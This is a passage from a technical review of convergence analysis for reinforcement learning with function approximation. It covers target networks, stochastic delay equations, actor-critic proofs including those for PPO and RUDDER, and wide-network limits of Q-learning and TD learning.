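In the symmetric method, each network learns from targets that the other computes, and both losses include a penalty on the difference between the two networks' predictions. The penalty's weight, β, controls the speed of training.

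For tables, the paper proves that both networks' estimates converge to Q⋆ with probability one. Take the larger of the largest absolute entry in the first table and √γ times the largest absolute entry in the second. Without rewards, the asymmetric equations shrink this measure, so the rescaled equation is stable, as the Borkar-Meyn theorem requires. Applying the same measure to the errors shows that every trajectory converges to Q⋆.

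The paper also bounds the error when training has reduced both losses to at most ε. For the asymmetric method, no entry of the learner's table is further from Q⋆ than

√(εN)/(1−γ) + γ√(2εN/β)/(1−γ)

where N is the number of state-action pairs. The bound is loose. With N = 1,000, ε = 0.0001, γ = 0.99 and β = 50 it is about 38, while no value can exceed 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

With shared linear features, asymmetric tracking can lose the benefit of a target network. The averaged target update is βG(θ − θ′). If β is small, θ settles at F(θ′), and the slow equation becomes

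dθ′/dt = βG (F(θ′) − θ′) = β h(θ′)

The G from the gradient cancels the G⁻¹ from the complete fit, which leaves the equation for a learner with no target network. In the example with states A to D, the limiting equation diverges for every positive β, whereas an ordinary soft update with a small enough rate converges. The gradient moves θ′ in proportion to how often the data contain each state, so the target weight for B lags just as θ₂ does. Neural networks may also introduce new equilibria, because the second network can get stuck at a local minimum before it matches the first.

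The experiments compared both methods with standard deep Q-learning on small control tasks. On CartPole, Lee and colleagues tried copying periods from 1 to 500 and values of β from 0.01 to 100. Standard deep Q-learning did best with a period of 10, where it learned slightly better than either new method. The three methods were about level on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link arm, and the new ones learned faster on Pendulum. On average, the three methods performed comparably, and the new ones were slightly less sensitive to their settings.

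The new methods often learned faster at first, but their performance frequently collapsed. The paper attributes the collapses to overshooting in the target's gradient updates, though it does not test that explanation, and suggests clipping the loss.

### A random equation with a delay

Limiting equations leave out noise. Lu and Mo (2025), in *Approximation to Deep Q-Network by Stochastic Delay Differential Equations*, keep it, along with the copying period:

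dX = h(X, X′) dt + √(aΣ + δI) dB

X′ is the value of X at the last copy to the target network, so this equation has a delay. B is Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk, and Σ is the covariance of the noise in a single update. The constant δ comes from extra noise that the authors add to the weights at every step to stand in for exploration.

The theorem needs strong assumptions:

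- the samples from the replay buffer are independent and come from a fixed distribution
- rewards are normally distributed, with bounded means and variances
- the predictions are bounded over all possible weights, and so are their first four derivatives with respect to the weights

A network with a linear output layer, the usual kind for Q-values, violates the last assumption because its predictions grow in proportion to the output weights.

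The result compares the distribution of the weights after T updates with that of X at algorithm time aT. The measure is the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the outcomes of one distribution to produce the other. For a ≤ δ ≤ 1 and small enough a, it is at most

K √(aδ) (1 + |ln a| + δ/a^¼)

where K depends on T, the copying period, the network and the starting weights. The bound goes to zero with the step size.

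But T is fixed, so the algorithm time aT that the theorem covers also goes to zero. Over a fixed number of updates, the weights and the solution each move at most on the order of √(aδ) from their common starting point, on average. They are therefore that close to each other whatever the equation's drift, and the theorem adds nothing as the step size shrinks. Covering a fixed stretch of algorithm time requires T to grow like 1/a, and the theorem does not specify how K grows with T. The proof contains a factor of e^((L+4)aT), where L measures how abruptly h can change, so the bound also loosens exponentially with algorithm time, as bounds from Gronwall's inequality do.

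Lu and Mo also suggest that the delay explains why target networks make training more stable. They cite a result that a delay in the noise term of such equations often reduces fluctuations, but they do not prove that this happens in their equation.

The one-state learner gives some support for it. With a small constant step size a and reward variance 1, its estimate has a long-run variance of about a/(2(1−γ)). Copying the target only after long periods lowers this to about a/(2(1−γ²)), a reduction by a factor of 1 + γ, or nearly 2 at γ = 0.99. But copying every 5/a updates also makes the learner approach the true value about five times more slowly. Without a target network, a step size five times smaller would slow the learner equally and cut the variance fivefold.

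## How are learners with a separate policy network analysed?

Deep Q-learning picks the action with the highest predicted value. An actor-critic learner instead has a separate policy, the actor, whose weights w determine the probability π(a|x; w) of each action a in state x. The actor learns from the predictions of the critic, which is a value function with weights θ, as before. The action probabilities change smoothly with w, so the averaged update doesn't jump as it does with greedy choices. The actor can also learn much more slowly than the critic, so the two-time-scale theorem can be used.

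### Climbing expected reward

Let J(w) be the reward that the policy earns, either per step in the long run or in total per episode. The policy gradient theorem gives its slope:

∇J(w) = average of Q(x, a) ∇log π(a|x; w)

Here Q is the true Q-function of the current policy, and the average runs over the state-action pairs that the policy visits. The gradient of the log-probability, or score, is the direction in which moving w makes action a more likely. Kumar, Koppel and Ribeiro (2019), in *On the Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Method for Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same formula for discounted rewards, where later visits count for less and the average is multiplied by 1/(1−γ). In every state the scores average to zero over the actions, so adding the same amount to Q for every action in a state doesn't change the result.

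Take the agent with one state and two actions that earn 1 and 2. A greedy Q-learner could stick with the worse action forever. Let the actor choose the better action with probability p = 1/(1+e^(−w)). The scores are 1 − p for the better action and −p for the worse one, and the formula gives

dw/dt = p(1 − p)

This is positive for every w, so the actor always moves towards the better action. The weight keeps growing, like the logarithm of algorithm time, because p approaches 1 without reaching it. From p = ½, a million updates with steps of 1/n raise p only to about 0.91. Since the weight grows without bound, even the simplest policy-gradient learner violates the boundedness condition of the tracking theorem.

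### The critic's error in the actor's equation

The actor doesn't know Q. It could use the reward that actually followed each action, but that is noisy, and each new estimate starts from nothing. A critic pools experience across many updates:

- critic: θ(n+1) = θ(n) + a(n) δ(n) ∇Q(x, a; θ(n))
- actor: w(n+1) = w(n) + b(n) Q(x, a; θ(n)) ∇log π(a|x; w(n))

The TD error δ now uses the action that the policy picks next instead of a max. If b(n)/a(n) goes to zero, the critic settles at some F(w) while the actor barely moves, and the actor's limiting equation is

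dw/dt = average of Q(x, a; F(w)) ∇log π(a|x; w)

We can split the right-hand side into the true gradient and an error:

dw/dt = ∇J(w) + average of [Q(x, a; F(w)) − Q(x, a)] ∇log π(a|x; w)

The error can reverse the actor's direction, as a shortened version of Young and Sutton's problem shows. An episode starts in state A. Going left earns −1 and leads to D, which pays 1. Going right earns −1 and leads to E, which pays 3. Right is therefore worth 2 and left is worth 0. The critic learns from complete returns but has only two weights, one shared by "left at A" and E, the other by "right at A" and D. If the actor goes right with probability p, the critic settles at 3p for the first weight and 1 + p for the second. The actor's equation becomes

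dw/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

whereas the true gradient is 2p(1 − p). The actor stops at p = ½ and earns 1 per episode when it could earn almost 2. Two-time-scale separation doesn't help here, because the critic has already settled.

### Compatible features

The critic affects the actor only through the average product of the critic's predictions and the scores. Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) therefore concluded that the critic's features should span the scores, and Richard Sutton and colleagues reached the same conclusion independently at about the same time. Suppose the features do span the scores, and the critic predicts Q as the weighted sum of features that gives the least-squares fit. The remaining error is then uncorrelated with everything the features can express, including the scores, so the error term in the actor's equation is exactly zero, however bad the predictions are.

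The example needs only one feature, equal to the score, which is 1 − p for right, −p for left, and 0 in D and E. The best-fitting weight is 2, so the critic predicts 2(1 − p) for right, −2p for left, and 0 in D and E. Every prediction is wrong, but the two at A differ by the correct amount, so the actor's equation becomes dw/dt = 2p(1 − p).

The critic thus needs no more weights than the actor, however many states there are. *On Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Konda and Tsitsiklis, 2003) gives the full analysis and includes the example of a warehouse that restocks to meet random demand. The stock can be any real number, so there are infinitely many states. A good policy tops the stock up to a target level, which the actor sets with a single weight, and the critic needs only one feature.

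The critic reaches the least-squares fit only if it learns from complete returns. With eligibility traces that fade by a factor λ at each step, it settles on different weights, and Konda and Tsitsiklis show that the actor's direction is then off by at most a constant times 1 − λ. In the example, the critic's weight settles at 2λ, so the actor follows λ times the true gradient. At λ = 0 the actor gets no signal, because both actions earn an immediate reward of −1 and the critic predicts 0 for both next states.

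Their theorem covers Markov noise from a single endless run, even though the data change as the actor changes. The actor's step includes a factor that shrinks when the critic's weights are large, which limits how fast the actor can move. The step sizes must separate slightly faster than the general theorem requires. Specifically, the sum over n of some power of b(n)/a(n) must be finite. Steps of 1/n^0.6 and 1/n qualify, but 1/n and 1/(n log n) don't. With complete returns, the gradient of J repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero, with probability one. With λ < 1, its size repeatedly falls below any chosen ε, provided λ is close enough to 1. Neither result shows that the actor's weights converge or requires them to stay bounded.

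The theorem requires every policy the actor can express to mix its states at some minimum rate. It also requires the features to stay clearly distinct from one another and from a constant, whatever the actor's weights. The example violates this second condition as p approaches 1, because the scores are then almost always close to zero. The critic's weight approaches 2 at a rate of p(1 − p), which is about 25 times slower at p = 0.99 than at p = ½, so an actor that becomes nearly deterministic can change faster than its critic can follow.

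### Using the TD error in both updates

Most later algorithms use a critic that predicts state values V(x; θ), and use its TD error to update both networks. If the values are correct, the TD error is an unbiased estimate of how much better the chosen action is than the policy's average, so it usually gives less noisy updates than Q itself. *Natural Actor–Critic Algorithms* (Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues, 2009) gave the first convergence proofs for actors updated this way, with linear critics and the long-run average reward as the objective. Its TD error subtracts an estimate of the average reward instead of discounting future rewards.

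The actor's equation again has an error term:

dw/dt = ∇J(w) + e(w)

Write δ̄(x) for the average TD error in state x once the critic has settled, and d(x) for the share of time that the policy spends there. Bhatnagar and colleagues show that e(w) is the sum over states of d(x)∇δ̄(x). They also show that the sum of d(x)δ̄(x) is zero for every policy. Differentiating this second sum turns the error into something easier to read:

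e(w) = −sum over x of δ̄(x) ∇d(x)

An error in the critic's value estimate for a state matters only if the actor can change how often the agent visits that state. If the critic persistently underestimates the values of states in a region, its TD errors there are positive on average, and the actor's updates push the policy towards that region too weakly.

The theorem states that for any tolerance, if e(w) is small enough under every policy, the actor's weights end up within that tolerance of the local maxima of J. The algorithm projects the weights back into a bounded region. In the one-state example, this would leave w at the edge of the region, where the gradient isn't zero. Bhatnagar and colleagues give two reasons why they couldn't drop the projection. J is a Lyapunov function when the values are stored in a table, but not once the error term is present, and it is unclear whether the rescaled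 equation of the Borkar-Meyn theorem has a limit. In their experiments, the weights stayed bounded without projection.

These results describe the limit of infinite training. Kumar and colleagues gave rates for finite training by treating the actor's step as gradient ascent with a biased gradient, where more critic updates per actor step reduce the bias. With a TD critic, the training needed to reach accuracy ε grows like 1/ε² for finitely many states and 1/ε⁴ for continuous ones. Their analysis assumes independent samples. On a navigation task, the critic method with the best rate converged faster than the others, but to a worse policy. In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis for Single-Loop (Natural) Actor-Critic with Compatible Function Approximation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) analyse the case with compatible features. They note that the earlier bounds guarantee convergence only to a neighbourhood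 of a stationary point, and that the size of this neighbourhood depends partly on the critic's error.

### PPO and RUDDER with neural networks

*Convergence Proof for Actor-Critic Methods Applied to PPO and RUDDER* (Holzleitner, Gruber and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to deep networks. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can move the policy. RUDDER is designed for tasks where the reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. Its critic, typically a recurrent network, predicts an episode's total reward from the sequence of states and actions. RUDDER uses this prediction to reassign the reward to the earlier steps responsible for it.

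Each update uses one complete episode, sampled afresh with the current weights. The noise therefore has mean zero given the past, and there is no Markov noise from the agent's path. The two-time-scale theorem behind the proof, by Karmakar and Bhatnagar, also allows an extra process that influences both updates. Holzleitner and colleagues use it to carry the previous weights, a fading penalty and a policy that becomes greedier during training. They assume that

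- there are finitely many states and actions, rewards are bounded, and each state includes the time step
- the networks are at least three times differentiable in their weights, the weights stay in a bounded region, and the actor and critic share none of them
- for every fixed actor, the critic's loss has finitely many critical points (points where its gradient is zero), all of them isolated local minima
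- near the starting weights, the actor's loss has a single local minimum once the critic has settled
- both step-size sequences meet the usual conditions, and the actor's shrink faster

The theorem shows that, with probability one, the weights converge to a local minimum of both losses. Which minimum they reach depends on where training started, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the resulting policy is good.

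The proof relies on weight decay, a ridge penalty, to keep the weights bounded. It also needs the weights to stay in a particular neighbourhood of the starting point, and Holzleitner and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for this is heuristic. In the PPO losses as they write them, weight decay is part of the penalty whose coefficient fades to zero, so its pull towards zero fades too. Without a permanent pull, the weight of the one-state actor can grow without bound, because its best value is infinite.

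Isolated critical points are also rare in neural networks. If a critic is at a critical point of its loss, we can copy one of its hidden units and split the unit's output weight between the two copies. The larger network computes the same function, and its loss has zero gradient however we split the weight, so these critical points form a line. Permanent weight decay would prevent this, but weight decay that fades to zero would not.

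A more serious problem concerns the actor. The proof treats the actor's limiting equation as gradient descent on the actor's loss, which for PPO is minus the expected reward. But the update uses the critic's estimate, so the equation contains the error term from above. The two-weight critic for states A, D and E gives a counterexample. Let the probability p of going right be a smooth function of w that peaks at 0.9 when w = 0 and falls below ½ on both sides. The critic's loss has one minimum for every w, and the expected reward has one maximum, at w = 0, so the theorem predicts that the actor goes there. The actor's equation is

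dw/dt = p′(w)(1 − 2p)

where p′ is the slope of p. This lowers p whenever it is above ½, so the actor leaves w = 0 and settles at p = ½.

The proof has a further gap for the version of PPO with a TD critic. This version computes targets from the critic's previous weights, which in the limit are the same as its current ones. The critic therefore follows a semi-gradient equation, whose solutions can circle, and not the gradient system that the proof assumes. The version that learns from complete returns avoids this problem. For that version, the proof holds if the critic can represent the Q-function of every policy exactly and the weights stay bounded and near their initial values, as the proof assumes.

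The algorithm in the proof also differs from PPO in practice:

| | In the proof | As people usually run PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on policy change | A penalty for moving away from the previous policy, which fades to zero | Clipping the ratio of new to old action probabilities |
| Data | One episode for one step | A large batch, reused for several passes |
| Optimiser | Plain gradient steps | Adam |
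| Step sizes | Shrinking, with the actor's shrinking faster | Constant or slowly falling, often the same for both networks |
| Weights | Separate networks | Often some shared layers |

The penalty would drop out of the limiting equation even if its coefficient stayed constant. The penalty compares each policy with the one before, and as the steps shrink, the two policies become identical and the penalty's slope goes to zero. This leaves the equation of a plain actor-critic learner, so the theorem can't explain why limiting the policy's movement helps in practice.

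Unlike earlier proofs, the analysis lets the policy become greedier during training, using a softmax whose sharpness rises from 1 to a finite β. Holzleitner and colleagues calculate how large β must be for the best action in every state to be identifiable from this softmax policy's Q-values. The required β grows roughly in proportion to episode length, and the calculation assumes that the network already ranks the best action first.

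### A deterministic actor trained on another policy's data

For a robot with continuous controls, the actor can output a single action π(x; w) instead of probabilities. The chain rule then gives the gradient as the derivative of Q with respect to the action times the derivative of the action with respect to w. Saxena, Khastagir and colleagues (2023) prove this formula for average reward in *Off-Policy Average Reward Actor-Critic with Deterministic Policy Search*, and extend it to data that another policy μ collected. The extension averages the same formula over the states that μ visits instead of those that π visits.

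The usual correction for such a mismatch reweights each sample by the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities. It fails here because two deterministic policies almost never pick the same action, so the ratio is undefined. Saxena and colleagues instead bound the resulting error in the gradient by Z‖w − w_μ‖, where w_μ are the weights of the policy that gathered the data. The constant Z contains a factor of 2^(n+1) for n state variables, which is 262,144 for a robot with 17, so the bound is of little use as a numerical estimate. But it implies that the error disappears as the two policies approach each other. With shrinking step sizes and a buffer of fixed size, this happens automatically if the data come from recent versions of the actor.

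The algorithm runs on three time scales, with the critic updating fastest, then its target network, then the actor. The practical version uses two critic networks and takes the smaller of their predictions. On simulated robots, it earned a higher average reward than the best on-policy algorithms for that objective.

Saxena and colleagues' theory covers less than their experiments. They prove convergence by the o.d.e. method and, for linear critics, show that reaching an ε-optimal stationary policy takes on the order of 1/ε^2.5 samples. They assume that each policy's state distribution settles exponentially fast, partly so that they can treat samples from the buffer as independent.

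### Two time scales with Markov noise

Each earlier two-time-scale theorem for Markov noise has a restriction that the theorem by Mahadevan and colleagues avoids. Karmakar and Bhatnagar's theorem, which the PPO proof uses, assumes that the weights stay bounded. Their later version drops that assumption, but it requires the data to stay in a bounded region and lets the slow weights affect the fast ones but not the reverse. Panda and Bhatnagar (2025) allow influence in both directions and unbounded data but rely on projection.

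Mahadevan and colleagues apply the new theorem to a critic with no actor, temporal-difference learning with gradient correction (TDC). TDC uses a second set of weights to estimate the term that the semi-gradient drops. They prove that TDC with eligibility traces converges with probability one for linear features and off-policy data, which nobody had shown before. The earlier theorems don't apply because the traces make the data unbounded.

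Actor-critic learners are the paper's standard example of two time scales, but the theorem doesn't cover the usual on-policy kind. It requires the data to come from one Markov chain with one long-run distribution, whereas an actor that gathers its own data changes the chain as it learns. The theorem also requires the rescaled slow equation to be stable, and the one-state actor doesn't meet this requirement. Its rescaled equation is dw/dt = 0, which doesn't pull large weights back, and the weight goes to infinity. Gathering data with a fixed policy would solve the first problem but not the second. The 2003 theorem on linear critics does cover actors that gather their own data along one endless run, because it allows the chain to change and its conclusion is about the gradient, not the weights.

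## What changes when the network is very wide?

The o.d.e. method as described so far keeps the network's size fixed and lets the step sizes shrink. For a neural network, the resulting path through weight space is hard to analyse. Another way to get a differential equation is to let the network grow instead. If the number of hidden units N and the number of updates increase together, each weight barely moves, but the predictions still change a great deal and follow a much simpler differential equation.

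Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2021), in *Asymptotics of Reinforcement Learning with Neural Networks*, took this route for Q-learning. They first posted the paper in 2019, and it later appeared in *Stochastic Systems*. The two routes differ in what they assume and what they conclude:

| | Shrinking steps | Growing width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What grows | The number of updates, for one network | The number of hidden units and of updates together |
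| Step size | Shrinks during the run | Constant during the run, of order 1/N |
| What follows the equation | The weights | The predictions, one per state-action pair |
| Boundedness | An assumption, or a separate proof | Follows automatically on a finite window |
| What the theorem describes | Where one run ends up | Where a run is at any time up to T |

### Predictions that move while the weights stand still

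The network has one hidden layer:

Q(x, a; θ) = (1/√N) × sum over i of cᵢ σ(wᵢ · (x, a))

Here (x, a) is a list of numbers describing the state and action, wᵢ holds the input weights of hidden unit i, cᵢ is its output weight, and σ is a smooth, bounded activation such as tanh. The weights start as random numbers with mean zero, drawn independently for each unit. The agent picks its actions uniformly at random throughout, but the proof works for any fixed policy that keeps trying every action in every state. The step size is 1/N, so one unit of algorithm time contains N updates.

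Suppose N is 10,000. The gradient with respect to an output weight contains the factor 1/√N, or 0.01, and the step size is 0.0001, so one update changes the weight by about a millionth of the TD error. Over 10,000 updates, the weight moves by about 0.01. This alters a prediction by only about 0.0001, but all 10,000 units change in a coordinated way, so together they move the prediction by about 1. In general, the weights move by about 1/√N per unit of algorithm time, while the predictions move by an amount that doesn't depend on N.

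Because the weights hardly move, the tangent kernel, which measures how much a step on one state-action pair changes the prediction for another, keeps its initial value. It is also no longer random, because an average over very many random units is practically a constant. For two pairs ζ and ζ′, its entry is

K(ζ, ζ′) = average of [σ(w·ζ) σ(w·ζ′) + c² σ′(w·ζ) σ′(w·ζ′) ζ·ζ′]

with the average taken over the initial distribution of a unit's weights. (Sirignano and Spiliopoulos write A for this matrix.) The limiting equation for the list of predictions Q is

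dQ/dt = K D (B(Q) − Q)

where D is the diagonal matrix of the shares of time that the agent spends on each pair, and B(Q) is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation.

Only the starting point is random in this equation, which the paper calls a random differential equation. The initial prediction is a sum of N independent terms with mean zero, divided by √N, so it tends to a normal distribution as N grows. Two runs with different initial weights follow the same equation from different starting points.

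The noise in the data averages out because each unit of time contains N noise terms of size about 1/N, and their sum is of order 1/√N. To handle Markov noise, the proof divides the time window into short blocks in which the predictions hardly change, and averages the data within each block.

The theorem holds on a fixed time interval from 0 to T as N goes to infinity, so it doesn't cover a network of fixed width that trains forever. If the solution of the limiting equation converges to Q⋆, we can choose a time by which it is close to Q⋆ and then a width at which the network is also close at that time, but the same network might still drift away later.

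### Only one equilibrium

A network of ordinary width can stop learning while its TD errors are still large, because the errors can cancel in the semi-gradient. The agent that alternated between two states settled at a weight of 1/3 in this way. In the wide limit this can't happen if K has an inverse and the agent visits every state-action pair, because K D (B(Q) − Q) = 0 then implies B(Q) = Q. This is the Bellman equation, whose only solution is Q⋆.

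Sirignano and Spiliopoulos prove that K has an inverse under mild conditions: the activation grows slowly and is not a polynomial, the initial weights are spread over the whole space of possible values, no input is a multiple of another, and the numbers of states and actions are finite. Because those numbers are finite, a very wide network has far more weights than a table would have entries, so it can represent any table.

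### Why the proof needs a small discount factor

An equation can have the right equilibrium and still not lead there. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos prove convergence from every starting point only if

γ < 2/(1 + m)

where m is the number of actions.

Their Lyapunov function is ½eᵀK⁻¹e, where e = Q − Q⋆ is the list of errors. The inverse kernel cancels the K in the equation, so the function changes at a rate of

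−(average of e²) + γ × (average of e × G)

where G(x, a) is the error in the largest prediction for the next state, averaged over next states. The first term shrinks the function and the second can increase it. The mean square of G can be as much as m times the mean square of e. This happens when all the error is on the action with the largest prediction, which a random agent picks only one time in m.

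The paper then bounds the product e × G by half the sum of the two squares, which gives 2/(1 + m). A slightly better bound uses the product of the two root-mean-squares (the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality) and gives γ < 1/√m:

| Actions | Limit in the paper, 2/(1+m) | Sharper limit, 1/√m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 18 | 0.105 | 0.24 |

Atari games have up to 18 joystick actions, and the usual discount factor for them is 0.99. With 18 actions, even the sharper limit on the discount factor would make a reward two steps away count for less than 6 per cent of an immediate one.

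The classical proof for tables has no such restriction. The average TD error at the pair with the largest error always has the sign that shrinks that error, and updates to other pairs don't change its prediction because K is diagonal for a table. A network's kernel has nonzero entries off the diagonal, so updates to other pairs also change the prediction with the largest error and can push it the wrong way.

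Training can still diverge when the network is very wide. One example is the agent with one state and two actions that earn −4 and 1, with γ = 0.9, which picks its actions by tossing a coin. Its correct solution was unstable with one weight and shared features. The same agent can instead use a very wide tanh network with initial weights of variance 1 and inputs (0.01, 0.1) for action 1 and (0.01, 0.2) for action 2. For inputs this small, tanh is almost linear, so the kernel is almost proportional to the products of the inputs. Its entries for action 1 with itself, action 1 with action 2, and action 2 with itself are roughly in the ratio 1:2:4.

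Suppose the predictions are too high by 1 for action 1 and by 2 for action 2. The average TD errors are

- action 1: 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8
- action 2: 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2

The TD error of action 2 would on its own lower that action's prediction, as in the classical proof. But each action gets half the updates, so with these kernel entries the prediction for action 2 rises at a rate of ½ × (2 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.2) = 0.4, and the prediction for action 1 rises at ½ × (1 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.2. Both errors grow by 20 per cent per unit of time, with time scaled so that the kernel's smallest entry is 1.

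The exact kernel differs slightly from these ratios, but the equation's two growth rates still have a positive sum and a positive product, so errors grow in every direction. Q⋆ is still the only equilibrium, but no trajectory that starts elsewhere reaches it. The example satisfies every assumption of the limit theorem.

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos hoped that their convergence result would extend to every γ below 1. The example rules this out unless one adds assumptions about the inputs or the data. With two actions, the equation always converges for γ below 0.71, and similar examples show that it can fail for every γ above about 0.83. These arguments don't settle the range between.

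### Why a finite horizon removes the restriction

The same paper proves convergence for every γ up to and including 1 when each episode lasts a fixed number of steps J. The network then gives a separate prediction Q(j, x, a) for each step j of the episode. All steps share the hidden layer, but each has its own output weights. These start independent with mean zero, so the interactions between steps cancel in the wide limit. The predictions Qⱼ for step j follow

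dQⱼ/dt = K Dⱼ (rⱼ + γ × average of max Qⱼ₊₁ − Qⱼ)

where Dⱼ holds the shares of each state-action pair at step j.

The reward at the end of the episode is known, so the targets for step J−1 are fixed. Learning them is ordinary regression, and those predictions converge. The targets for step J−2 then settle too, and the same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the start of the episode. With an infinite horizon, a change in a prediction can affect its own target, as in the example above, but a finite horizon prevents this feedback.

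The theorem gives no convergence rate, and in long episodes the targets for early steps may take a long time to become accurate. It also requires the agent to reach every state-action pair with positive probability at every step of the episode.

### Learning the values of one policy

TD learning for one fixed policy corresponds to the case of a single action, where the limit on γ is 1. The wide-network equation therefore converges for every discount factor below 1 and any chain of states, reversible or not.

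Brandfonbrener and Bruna needed a much stronger condition for networks of ordinary width, one that linked the kernel's condition number to how reversible the chain was, because their kernel K could change during training. If K is constant, eᵀK⁻¹e falls along every trajectory, but if K changes, K⁻¹ changes too, and eᵀK⁻¹e may rise even while the predictions improve.

Agazzi and Lu prove a related result for models whose output is multiplied by a factor s, without taking the width to infinity. If the model has enough weights to adjust the prediction for each state separately, its initial predictions are small and s is large enough, its predictions converge to V⋆ exponentially fast. The weights move by a distance proportional to 1/s.

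With fewer weights than states, the model converges to a nearby equilibrium. For one-step TD learning, its error there is at most 1/(1−γ) times the smallest error that the model's linear approximation around its starting weights could reach, plus a term that shrinks like 1/s. The 1997 bound of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy for linear features has the same 1/(1−γ) factor.

The second result requires the initial predictions to be zero, or close to it. To achieve this, one can initialise half of the hidden units at random and make the other half copies of them with the opposite output weights, so that each pair cancels. Agazzi and Lu did this when they trained small ReLU networks on rings of states. A network with 100 hidden units, trained on 30 states with s = 500, converged exponentially to the true values for each γ they tried between 0.8 and 0.9. A network with 10 hidden units, trained on 50 states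 with s = 100, settled at local equilibria.

This work built on the analysis of supervised learning. Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced the neural tangent kernel in 2018, and several groups applied it to reinforcement learning in 2019. Qi Cai and colleagues proved finite-time error bounds for a modified version of TD learning with wide ReLU networks. Pan Xu and Quanquan Gu did the same for Q-learning with deep ReLU networks and Markov data. Unlike limit theorems, these bounds apply to a particular width and number of updates, but they also rely on the weights staying close to where they started.

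### The price of a fixed kernel

The kernel in the limiting equation depends only on the activation, the inputs and the distribution of the initial weights, so the agent's experience doesn't change it. If two screens of a game look alike in the network's inputs, a step that raises the value of one will raise the value of the other by a fixed fraction of that increase throughout training, even if one screen leads to a win and the other to a loss.

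An infinitely wide network under this scaling is in effect a linear learner whose features are the gradients of the network at its random starting weights. It has enough features to represent any table, which is why its equilibrium is correct. But it lacks feature learning, which many people consider the main advantage of neural networks over older methods. The fixed features also cause the instability in the two-action example, because they are nearly the same for both actions and training cannot separate them further.

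### A scaling under which features move

If the network divides the sum over its hidden units by N instead of √N and takes steps of order 1 instead of 1/N, the weights themselves move by an amount that doesn't shrink as N grows. Each hidden unit then behaves like a particle. Its velocity is the average of the TD error times the gradient of the unit's own output, and the TD error depends on all the other particles through the network's prediction. In the limit of infinitely many particles, one follows the density ρ of the whole cloud, which satisfies a partial differential equation:

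∂ρ/∂t = −div(ρ g), where g(θ, ρ) = average of δ ∇σ(x, a; θ)

Here θ is the weights of a single unit, and div(ρ g) is the rate at which particles flow out of each point. Physicists use equations of this form for fluids. Researchers call this wide-network setting the mean-field regime.

Agazzi and Lu prove that if the cloud of weights converges under this equation, the predictions at the limit are exactly V⋆. They assume that a wide enough network can approximate any value function and that the initial weights are sufficiently spread out. This spread leaves some weights in a position to reduce any remaining error, so the cloud can't settle while there are errors. They do not prove that the cloud converges, so it might circle or spread out indefinitely.

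Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Can Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Learn Representation?*, supply part of the missing argument. They also multiply the network's output by a factor s, here in addition to the 1/N scaling. Because TD learning has no loss to descend, they measure how far the cloud of weights is from a cloud that solves the problem. They use the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is based on the mean squared distance the particles would have to travel between the two clouds.

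This distance falls as long as the mean squared error of the predictions is larger than a constant divided by (1−γ)s. Adding up the decreases over a run of length T shows that the smallest mean squared error at any time during the run is at most

C₁/(2(1−γ)T) + C₂/((1−γ)s)

where C₁ measures how far the solution's distribution of weights is from the initial distribution and C₂ is a constant that doesn't depend on T or s. At γ = 0.99 the second term is 100 C₂/s.

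The bound guarantees better accuracy as s grows, but the features then move less, because the squared distance the cloud travels shrinks like 1/s². If s grows like √N, the network is back in the fixed-kernel regime. The theorem therefore shows that a network can move its features and still come close to the right predictions, but not that it can move them far and reach the right predictions exactly.

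The bound also applies to the best point in the run, not the last, and it assumes independent samples. A finite-width network's error in following the partial differential equation can grow exponentially with T, so this theorem also describes finite windows.

For Q-learning, Zhang and colleagues need a further condition on the exploration policy. For any two functions Q₁ and Q₂ that the network can represent, the mean squared difference between them must be at least (γ+κ)² times the mean squared difference between their largest values in each state, for some κ > 0. They call the condition strong and knew of no weaker one, even for linear features.

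The condition restricts the discount factor just as the wide-network equation does. When two functions differ only in the value of one action in one state, and that action has the largest value under both, the condition requires the agent to choose it in that state with probability at least (γ+κ)². With m actions, at least one has probability 1/m or less, so γ must be below 1/√m, whatever the exploration policy. A network that can adjust one entry without changing the others can therefore meet the condition only for γ below 0.71 with two actions and below 0.24 with 18. Letting the features move does not remove the restriction, because it comes from the mismatch between the exploring agent's data and the max in the target.

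### Actor-critic learners

Wide actor-critic learners should avoid this restriction, because a critic that evaluates the current actor has no max in its target. *Weak Convergence Analysis of Online Neural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lam, Sirignano and Wang, 2026; first posted in 2024) shows that they do. Both networks have one hidden layer of N units with 1/√N scaling, and both update after every step of the agent. As N grows, their outputs approach solutions of a pair of coupled differential equations with random starting points.

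The algorithm's critic learns from an ordinary run, and its actor learns from a second run that jumps back to a random starting state with probability 1−γ at each step. These jumps make the second run visit states in the discounted proportions that the policy gradient formula requires. The agent mostly samples from the actor's probabilities but picks a random action with probability η.

Unlike in the two-time-scale theorem, the critic's step size stays constant, at a multiple of 1/N, and only the actor's shrinks during the run. The exploration probability η also shrinks, but more slowly than the actor's step size, because the critic must keep up with changes in the actor and can correct its prediction for an action only when the agent tries it. If the actor has nearly stopped choosing an action, the agent tries it with a probability of about η/m.

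Georgoudios, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Effects and Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Actor Critic Algorithms*, give a concrete schedule. At algorithm time t, the actor's rate is proportional to 1/(1+t) and the exploration probability is

η = 1/(1 + log²(1+t))

The critic's error shrinks at the same rate as η because the critic learns the values of the exploring policy, which differ from the actor's by an amount proportional to η. This also biases the actor, but the product of the two schedules integrates to π/2 over all time, so the bias has a limited total effect.

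The schedule lowers η slowly. With 10,000 hidden units, η is still 4.5 per cent after a million updates and falls to 1 per cent only after about 200 million.

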